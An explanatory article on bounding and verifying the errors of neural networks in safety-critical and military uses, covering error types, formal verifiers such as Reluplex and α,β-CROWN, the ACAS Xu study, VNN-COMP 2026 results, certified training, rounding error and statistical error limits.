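# Limiting the errors of neural networks when someone must answer for their decisions

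## What it means to limit a neural network's errors

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers describing a situation, such as the pixels of a photograph, into numbers that represent an answer. Engineers train the network with an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a large collection of examples, rather than writing out the steps to the answer themselves. Neural networks detect pedestrians for driver-assistance systems and tumours in medical scans, and developers have proposed them for aircraft and weapons. They make mistakes that can kill people in these fields, and a person or an organisation has to answer for those mistakes.

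Limiting a neural network's errors means giving grounds for believing that its mistakes will stay within bounds people can accept. Those grounds take several forms, which an invented example helps to distinguish. An air-defence operator watches aircraft on a screen. Radar and cameras supply a track for each aircraft, a running record of its position, speed, height and appearance. A network labels each track "civil" or "military", and the operator decides how to respond.

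### From input to decision

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of nodes, each of which performs a small operation on numbers and passes the result along. Most of the work consists of two operations. An affine step multiplies its inputs by constants, called weights, that are set during training, then adds up the products and one more constant. An activation function then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In Albarghouthi's smallest example, the affine step computes 2x + 1 and a ReLU follows it, so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0.

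Engineers arrange the nodes in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, work through a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two middle layers and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

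With inputs of 1 and 0.5, the first layer gives 1.5 and 0.5, the second gives 3 and 0, and the outputs are 3 and −6. Each output is the score for one possible answer, and the usual rule is to pick the answer with the highest score. A network for recognising images works the same way, but with millions of weights.

Many networks end with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Scores of 2 for "military" and 0 for "civil" become about 0.88 and 0.12. Albarghouthi reads these values as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers scored at 0.88 are right 88% of the time.

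A designer can also replace the highest-score rule with a threshold, for example by applying the label "military" only when its score reaches 0.95. The same aircraft, with the same score of 0.88, then gets the label "civil". In the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the Cambridge researcher Taniel Yusef said that moving a decision boundary can put an object inside or outside the set of targets, and that people choose where the boundary goes.

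### Why the mistakes are hard to foresee

A programmer who wrote the labelling software by hand might include the rule "if the aircraft sends a civil identification code and keeps to an airway, label it civil". A reviewer can read that line and see how it could fail, for example if a military aircraft sends a false code. The network contains no such line, because any rule it follows is spread across the weights it learned from examples. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes neural networks as programs that emerge from data without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation.

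Aviation safety has long relied on developers tracing each requirement through the design to the code and back, as they do under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what aviation certification can teach AI governance, no one can do this for a neural network, because the training process and the weights replace source code and the requirements specify neither. The paper quotes an aviation report, CoDANN II, which describes the link between a network's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

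A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Often it can cover only part of what a neural network should do, because nobody can write the full requirement. Alan Turing was able to prove in 1949 that a short program computed factorials because mathematics defines a factorial exactly. No comparable definition exists for a cat in a photograph, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people turn to learning for such tasks.

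Public debate tends to confuse random outputs with sensitivity to small changes in the input. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked witnesses before the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee how anyone could control machines that behave differently in what look like identical circumstances. Some systems, notably those that generate text, do choose among outputs at random, whereas a labelling network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. But two scenes that look identical to a person almost never produce identical inputs, and a tiny difference can be enough to change the output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Training on more examples does not fully solve this. Stability around an input depends on how the network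 responds to all the neighbouring inputs, most of which appear in no data set, so *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* treats it as a property that networks cannot learn from data alone.

Larger departures from the training examples also cause errors. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which deals with perception in automated driving, lists poor performance in rare or novel conditions among the main weaknesses of networks. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, warned the House of Lords committee that an enemy in war will deliberately behave in ways that were absent from the system's training.

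### Which errors, and where they fall

An error is an output that differs from the correct answer, or from what the specification allows. If "military" is the label that raises the alarm, the aircraft network produces a false positive when it labels a civil airliner military and a false negative when it labels a military aircraft civil. A false positive could contribute to an attack on passengers, while a false negative could let an attacker through. Raising the threshold for "military" can reduce false positives and add false negatives, but never the reverse. Two networks with the same overall accuracy may therefore pose quite different dangers.

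It also matters whether errors are random, meaning unconnected with any condition an observer could name, or recur when a particular condition holds. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested a publicly available image network on 202,599 photographs of human faces. The correct answer was always "person", and the network gave it for 94.44% of the photographs. On the 2,947 photographs of women wearing hats, it was wrong 69% of the time, probably because it responded to the hat and answered "artifact". Someone who knew only the average would be badly misled about the network's accuracy on women in hats.

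Recurring errors are a bigger problem for a safety case than random ones. A second look a few seconds later may correct a random error, but it will probably repeat an error caused by rain if the rain is still falling. For example, in October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, copes with reduced visibility. It later upgraded the investigation after finding nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and conditions such as glare and dust. In July 2026 NHTSA was still gathering evidence, and it asked Tesla for more in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Nine crashes give a regulator reason to examine those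 conditions separately, but they don't give an error rate, which would also require a count of the times the system coped with glare or dust.

The invented aircraft network has a test record that raises the same suspicion. Its developers ran it on 3,000 labelled tracks, that is, tracks whose true type they already knew, and it made 12 errors:

| Conditions | Tracks tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|
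| Clear daylight | 2,000 | 2 |
| Night or rain | 1,000 | 10 |
| All | 3,000 | 12 |

Parameterising an error means stating it as a function of named conditions. The developers would supply a rule that gives the error limit for each combination of light, weather and perhaps range, instead of one figure for every track. This fits van Diggelen's advice to the House of Lords committee to identify well-defined contexts, test the system for those, and not use AI whose behaviour people find very unpredictable.

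A useful condition is one that people can describe without knowing which answers were wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues observe that anyone can find a group with a very high error rate by collecting all the wrong answers, which reveals nothing new. Their method finds weaknesses only along the dimensions that someone has listed beforehand. If nobody records the height of the aircraft, for example, the method cannot separate a weakness confined to low-flying ones from the average error rate.

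### Four claims that people call a bound on error

Engineers and officials use "bounding the error" to mean quite different things. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, finds that readers often cannot tell how certain a published bound is, such as whether a collision is impossible under the stated assumptions or only unlikely. The phrase can refer to at least four claims, any of which can be true when the others are false.

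A worst-case bound guarantees, by proof, that no input in a given range gives a forbidden output. For the small network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a reader can check such a bound by eye. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so y₁ is never below zero and y₂ is never above it, which means no input makes the second score larger than the first. Real networks need specialised proof methods. A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions. One desirable property of these networks is that they turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

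A worst-case bound applies only within the stated range, and any gap in the specification is also a gap in the bound. For the aircraft network, engineers might prove that small changes in measured speed never alter the label on a given track, but that label could still be wrong. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, adds that such proofs are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the surroundings. Much of the work on image networks considers small numerical changes to the pixels, whereas cameras in use also have to deal with rain and fog.

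**The network is wrong in at most a given share of cases.** This claim is based on testing a sample, and the limit carries a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure would give a true limit over repeated samples. The limit does not identify in advance which cases the network will get wrong, and it can hold for the whole population of tracks while the network fails on most tracks of one uncommon type. *Science of Safe AI* adds that sampling may miss rare events and that the result may not hold if the inputs change. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the House of Lords committee that a component's behaviour depends on how the training data relate to the test data, and how both relate to the data the system receives in real use. An error rate measured on peacetime traffic might therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on the first day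 of a war.

**A limit can also apply to a single decision, as a stated uncertainty.** The network might attach a score to the label "military", or return a prediction set, which is a group of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. An operator can then look harder at the doubtful tracks, which an average would not identify. Van Diggelen favoured designs that report uncertainty and unfamiliar situations, so that people learn over time when to step in.

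The stated uncertainty may itself be unreliable. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, warned the committee that a system may not correctly recognise the situation it is in. A network can also give a high score to a wrong interpretation of a scene. Even an accurate statement of uncertainty can be useless, as with the set "civil or military", which always contains the right answer but gives the operator no information.

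**The whole system stays safe when the network is wrong.** This claim is about the safeguards around the network, which can allow it to err fairly often without disaster. In runtime assurance, a simpler and trusted monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs, and a fallback takes over when an output could be unsafe. The air-defence unit might forbid any engagement based on the network's label alone, so that if the network mislabels an airliner, the unit makes a radio call instead of firing.

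This approach depends on the monitor noticing a problem and the fallback working in time. *Science of Safe AI* points out that during operation nobody has the correct answer to compare with the output. Rare events add to the difficulty because, as Calder explained, it can be very hard to distinguish an error from something unusual that really happened. Tesla's cars had a monitor that was supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In findings quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the regulator concluded that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla later updated the detector, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

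### Accountability and interpretability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision and can face consequences for it. A machine cannot fill that role. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told the House of Lords committee that he welcomed the British government's statement that responsibility and accountability for using weapons cannot pass to machines. Ramchurn said that in practice this requires a record of where the data came from and whether a person, a machine or both together made each decision.

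Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a network gave an output. Many writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing, although Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that "interpretability" more often refers to how a model works as a whole.

People link accountability to error limits because a commander or manufacturer can hardly justify relying on a system without knowing beforehand how often and in what circumstances it goes wrong. They also link interpretability to error limits because users must understand what will trigger a weapon before they can judge the likely outcome of using it in a particular place, as Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 argued before the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee.

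## Proving what a network cannot output

A worst-case bound requires a proof, because even a narrow range of speeds and heights contains more combinations than anyone could test. A network with fixed weights is one long formula, so it is possible to prove facts about it without evaluating it at every point. Researchers call a program that looks for such proofs a "verifier".

### What a verifier has to decide

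Let f(x) stand for the scores that a network gives for an input x. The user chooses a set of inputs D and a property P, which the outputs must satisfy. The verifier then has to decide whether this statement is true:

- for every x in D, f(x) satisfies P.

For the aircraft network, D might contain every version of one airliner's track in which the measured speed is within 5 metres per second of the recorded speed. P might require "civil" to score higher than "military". Researchers call this kind of property local robustness because it concerns small changes around one known input. The verifier has to show that g(x), the score for "civil" minus the score for "military", is above zero for every x in D.

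A single input in D that breaks the property makes the statement false. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it.

A verifier checks a statement about a network and may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the statement is true whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the statement is true. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because it may miss one. An unsound verifier is more dangerous than an incomplete one because it can certify a faulty network, while an incomplete one only leaves some questions open.

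### Bounding an output by hand

A tiny network shows how the main methods work. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it can never exceed 1. A verifier has to derive this bound from the formulas.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but twice the true maximum. Reaching 2 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which is impossible because x₁ cannot be both larger and smaller than x₂. Interval bound propagation does not account for this because it handles each node separately. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*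 (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes interval bounds as requiring little computation but typically loose.

Linear relaxation preserves some of the connection between h₁ and h₂ by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Let z = x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z). The line (z + 1)/2 meets the graph of ReLU(z) at both ends of this range and never passes below it, so h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the same way, h₂ ≤ (−z + 1)/2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

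In general, if z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line. LeCates and Wu explain that a widely used method, CROWN, picks α by a rule of thumb, while its refinement α-CROWN searches for the values that give the tightest final bound. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within D needs no approximation, because it is already a straight line there.

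Linear relaxation doesn't always give the exact bound. Suppose the network also computes m = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which equals the smaller of h₁ and h₂. One of those two is always zero, so m is always zero. Interval propagation proves only that m ≤ 1, and linear relaxation with the best choice of lines proves only that m ≤ 0.5.

Splitting the problem into two cases closes the gap. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, which gives y ≤ 1. Since h₁ − h₂ is then never negative, the ReLU passes it through unchanged and m = h₁ − h₁ = 0. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the roles swap and the results are the same. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

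Branch and bound automates this. The verifier quickly computes a bound for all of D. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input. It then bounds each part and keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. Szász and colleagues point out that much or all of this work can run on graphics processors, which makes it much faster.

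The same idea can also be used to calculate the range of a network's possible outputs and how likely they are. TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that does this by dividing the input space into regions simple enough to analyse exactly. Its developers have shown that it works for small networks, but one of them, Daniel Kapla, said that a system like ChatGPT is much too complex for it.

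### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can usually rule out most combinations in large groups, but this is not guaranteed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly by running the network, but a method that always found violations quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

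The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the kind known as 3-SAT has a number of statements that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, at least one of which must hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute whether a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃ holds:

- clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 0 when all three conditions fail and 1 when any of them holds. The last node adds these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A few more ReLUs force each input to stay close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether the network can reach that total could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

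NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are far easier. Verifiers still run with a time limit because some questions could take too long, and a result of "unknown" often means only that the time ran out.

### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested a new verifier on the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes.

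Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. Unlike the aircraft-labelling network, it selects the option with the lowest score.

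Developers had previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out faults between the simulated cases. Earlier purpose-built verifiers could handle networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex, a newer verifier, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate numbers that may be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies as it runs. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

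Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on one network and others on dozens. They proved, for example, that none of 42 networks advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Another proof, that a network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, took 50 hours.

A proof of one of these properties covers only the conditions the property states. For example, the property that requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left applies to one network, and only when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, about 11 to 23 degrees to the left, and on a heading within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite. The proof does not cover an intruder at 450 feet. It also does not show whether the recommended turn would prevent a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

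Two of the ten properties were false. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the specification. The other failure was a real discrepancy in one network. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network was supposed to repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex ran out of time on a third property, and on four of the 45 networks for a fourth.

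The study also measured how the running time grows with the size of D. Around one test input, it took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 never altered the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

### Verifiers in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main part, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A smaller extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances. The 2025 competition had seven tools, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural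 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for failing to answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers. In a benchmark on classifying sentences, a tool named NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances but finished with −3,270 points because the organisers judged 86 of its other answers incorrect.

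The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 regular instances, or 93.8%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182, and received one penalty. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easier tests. Three tools answered all 186 questions about them within 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. Not all 47 refutations are hazards, because some violate the property that the original researchers had decided was too strict, and the competition also applies some properties to networks that the 2017 study left out.

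Results on other benchmarks varied widely. In this selection, parameters are the weights and added constants that training sets:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
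| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The properties for the VGG-16 network start with changes to a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour unexamined. Vision transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes instances that a simple method could already prove.

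The 93.8% figure does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new industrial network, because proposers select the instances, sometimes for their difficulty, and nearly a third of the regular track is questions about the very small sentence classifiers.

The scoring can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They can expose a false counterexample by running the network, but they normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. No competitor refuted any of ACT's answers, and they may all be right. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warned that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

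Two other benchmarks address this directly. One contains counterexamples that its creators designed to be hard to find, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark. The other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, which its creator translated into networks much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. Eventually, the organisers want verifiers to write out their proofs, as some already can, so that an independent program could check each step.

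### When a counterexample counts

The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the program that runs the network may calculate slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. But a property could be true as written and false under the looser limits, in which case a tool that proved it and a tool that "refuted" it could both count as correct.

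Under the new rule, the input must lie inside D, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the output against the original property. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool is penalised for it.

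Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and a tool reports an input for which it calculated y = 1.00002. If the organisers' run on that input gives 0.99995, the tool keeps its 10 points, and so does a rival that proved y ≤ 1. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the organisers' run also rounds numbers. A different version of the software might put a borderline result on the other side of the limit.

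### Networks built or trained to be provable

Developers can also choose a design that makes the proof easy, rather than analysing whatever network training produces. One approach limits how steeply the scores can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the score difference g in the aircraft network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and "civil" leads "military" by 0.6 on some track. Flipping the label would require g to fall by 0.6, but an input change smaller than 0.3 moves g by less than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so no such change can flip the label.

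If one unit of input represents 100 metres per second, the figure of 0.3 allows for speed errors of just under 30 metres per second, provided nothing else changes. Designers can obtain a constant for the whole network by multiplying the constants of its layers, and can restrict the weights to keep the product small. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) mentions such networks as a way to gain robustness. However, a network whose output changes only slightly whenever its input changes may be unable to distinguish two kinds of aircraft with nearly identical tracks.

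Designers can build a monotonic network so that, for example, the "military" score never falls when an aircraft's closing speed rises and everything else stays the same. They can ensure this by allowing no negative weights on any path from the closing speed to that score, because a ReLU never decreases when its input increases. To find the highest "military" score over a range of closing speeds, a verifier then needs to check only the highest speed. Ordinary training does not reliably produce this behaviour. In a 2026 benchmark on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions. But if the designers are wrong about how closing speed should affect the score for some aircraft, retraining cannot correct the error while the constraint remains.

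**Certified training** changes what the network learns rather than its design. Besides fitting each example, the training algorithm defines a small box around it, uses interval propagation to find the worst scores that any input in the box might produce, and adjusts the weights to improve those scores. The resulting network is easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image networks this way for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list their accuracy on ordinary test photographs and their certified accuracy, which is the share of photographs that a network gets right and for which α,β-CROWN also proves that no allowed change alters the answer. These are four of the six:

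| Network and allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Ten classes, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten classes, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 2/255 means the colour values of every pixel may shift by two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which a person would barely notice. Networks without certified training exceed 95% accuracy on the same ten classes. Protecting a network against these tiny changes therefore lowers its accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and protecting it against changes four times as large lowers it far more. The wider network's certified accuracy is lower than the standard network's, but α,β-CROWN left so many cases undecided that the true figure could be as high as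 about 75%.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify by these methods. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ. Let p stand for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and q for the probability that it gets the runner-up. The system's answer then stays the same for every input within the distance

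- R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With only two labels, q is 1 − p and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies of a track come out as "civil", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If only 90% do, R is about 0.32.

The formula doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. But each decision requires hundreds or thousands of runs, and noise strong enough to give a large radius also hides details that the network needs. The system also has to estimate a lower limit for p from a sample, because p can't be known exactly. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the sample supports only p ≥ 0.997 at 95% confidence, which limits R to about 0.69. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on a statistical estimate, and it applies to the majority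 answer rather than to the network's answer on a single run.

### What the specification leaves out

No formula defines what a civil aircraft looks like, which is the biggest gap in any specification for the aircraft network. Developers instead prove local robustness around known tracks. They could attempt a proof around each of the 3,000 test tracks. For the 12 tracks that the network gets wrong, a successful proof would show that it makes the same mistake on nearby tracks. No proof would cover an aircraft unlike any of the 3,000.

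Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes than small shifts in pixel values. One competition benchmark tests whether a network still recognises indoor objects after extremely small camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis. Other benchmarks add a second network that generates images from a few numbers, which control features such as the distance to a vehicle or the distortion of a handwritten digit. The verifier then proves a property for every image the generator can produce when those numbers stay within a given range. This brings the specification closer to what a camera might record, but the proof applies to real scenes only as far as the generator represents them faithfully, so it does not cover fog if the generator never produces fog.

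ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can state in those terms what the advice should be. Even there, experts can get a specification wrong, as they did with the unnecessarily strict property. For perception networks, proofs work best on narrow requirements, such as tolerance of a known sensor error, and developers need test data or a fallback controller for the other requirements.

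### From ideal arithmetic to the deployed network

Verification usually treats a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines, or even in two runs on the same machine. The rule that a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input therefore holds exactly only for the formula over real numbers.

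Rounding affects the verifiers too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of their tool, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would remove this weakness, but its proofs would still be about the ideal formula. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal formula but unsound for the network as deployed. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies at random.

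One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small fixed step, as a bank stores amounts in pence. Additions are then exact in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space, and the rounding error in each multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues point to it as a way to make verification hold in practice. Developers have to use fixed-point arithmetic when they run the network as well as when they verify it, and too coarse a step would reduce the network's accuracy.

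Rounding-error analysis uses ordinary arithmetic and calculates how far rounding can move the result. Beuzeville and colleagues start from the standard assumption that each operation gives the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is no larger in size than a small constant u that depends on the number format. After n operations, the combined factor differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu). For 1,000 operations, this bound is about 0.006% in the 32-bit format. In the 16-bit format, which saves memory and energy, the bound is about 95%, which is too large to be useful.

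That worst case requires nearly all the rounding errors to be in the same direction. If the errors average out to zero and earlier ones do not help predict later ones, n can be replaced by roughly its square root. The limit for 1,000 operations in the 16-bit format then drops to about 5% and holds with a probability of at least 97.8%. Ordinary rounding may not meet these conditions, but stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, does.

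Beuzeville and colleagues estimate the error in a network's scores by multiplying these factors by a condition number, which measures how strongly small changes affect the output. This relation is an approximation for small errors, so developers who need a full proof must also bound the terms it ignores. They can then include rounding error in the safety margin. Suppose a verifier proves that "civil" leads "military" by at least 0.02 throughout D, and the analysis shows that each deployed score is within 0.005 of its ideal value. The lead on the deployed system is then at least 0.01, so the label does not change. If the proved lead were only 0.008, rounding could reverse it.

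## Estimating how often a network is wrong

Developers cannot prove that the aircraft network labels most airliners correctly, but they can test it on labelled tracks and count the errors. From that count, they can calculate a statistical limit on the error rate.

### From a test record to a limit

Suppose a network has an unknown error rate p, and developers test it on n tracks drawn at random. If the tracks are independent, the chance that the network gets every one right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A network with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 tracks, so a perfect result on that test is only weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. With 300 tracks, the chance of no errors falls to 4.9%.

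The usual convention is to rule out every error rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the upper limit at a 95% confidence level:

- upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if a network makes no errors in a test, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of tracks tested. An error-free test of 300 tracks therefore supports a limit of 1%, and one of 3,000 tracks supports 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tracks. Raising the confidence level takes a much smaller increase, since about 4,600 error-free tracks support the 0.1% limit at 99% confidence.

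The aircraft network made 12 errors on its 3,000 tracks. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with errors. It finds the error rate p at which a test of this size would produce 12 errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

- the sum, for k from 0 to 12, of C(3000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(3000, k) is the number of ways to choose k tracks out of 3,000. The solution is about 0.65%, compared with the observed rate of 0.4%.

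This limit holds only if the tracks are independent of each other and new to the network. If the 3,000 tracks were 30 flights cut into 100 pieces each, a single odd aircraft could account for all 12 errors, and the evidence would be closer to that from 30 independent tracks. If developers retrain the network on the 12 errors and repeat the same test, it may well get a perfect score, but that score would not support any limit because the network has been trained on some of the test tracks.

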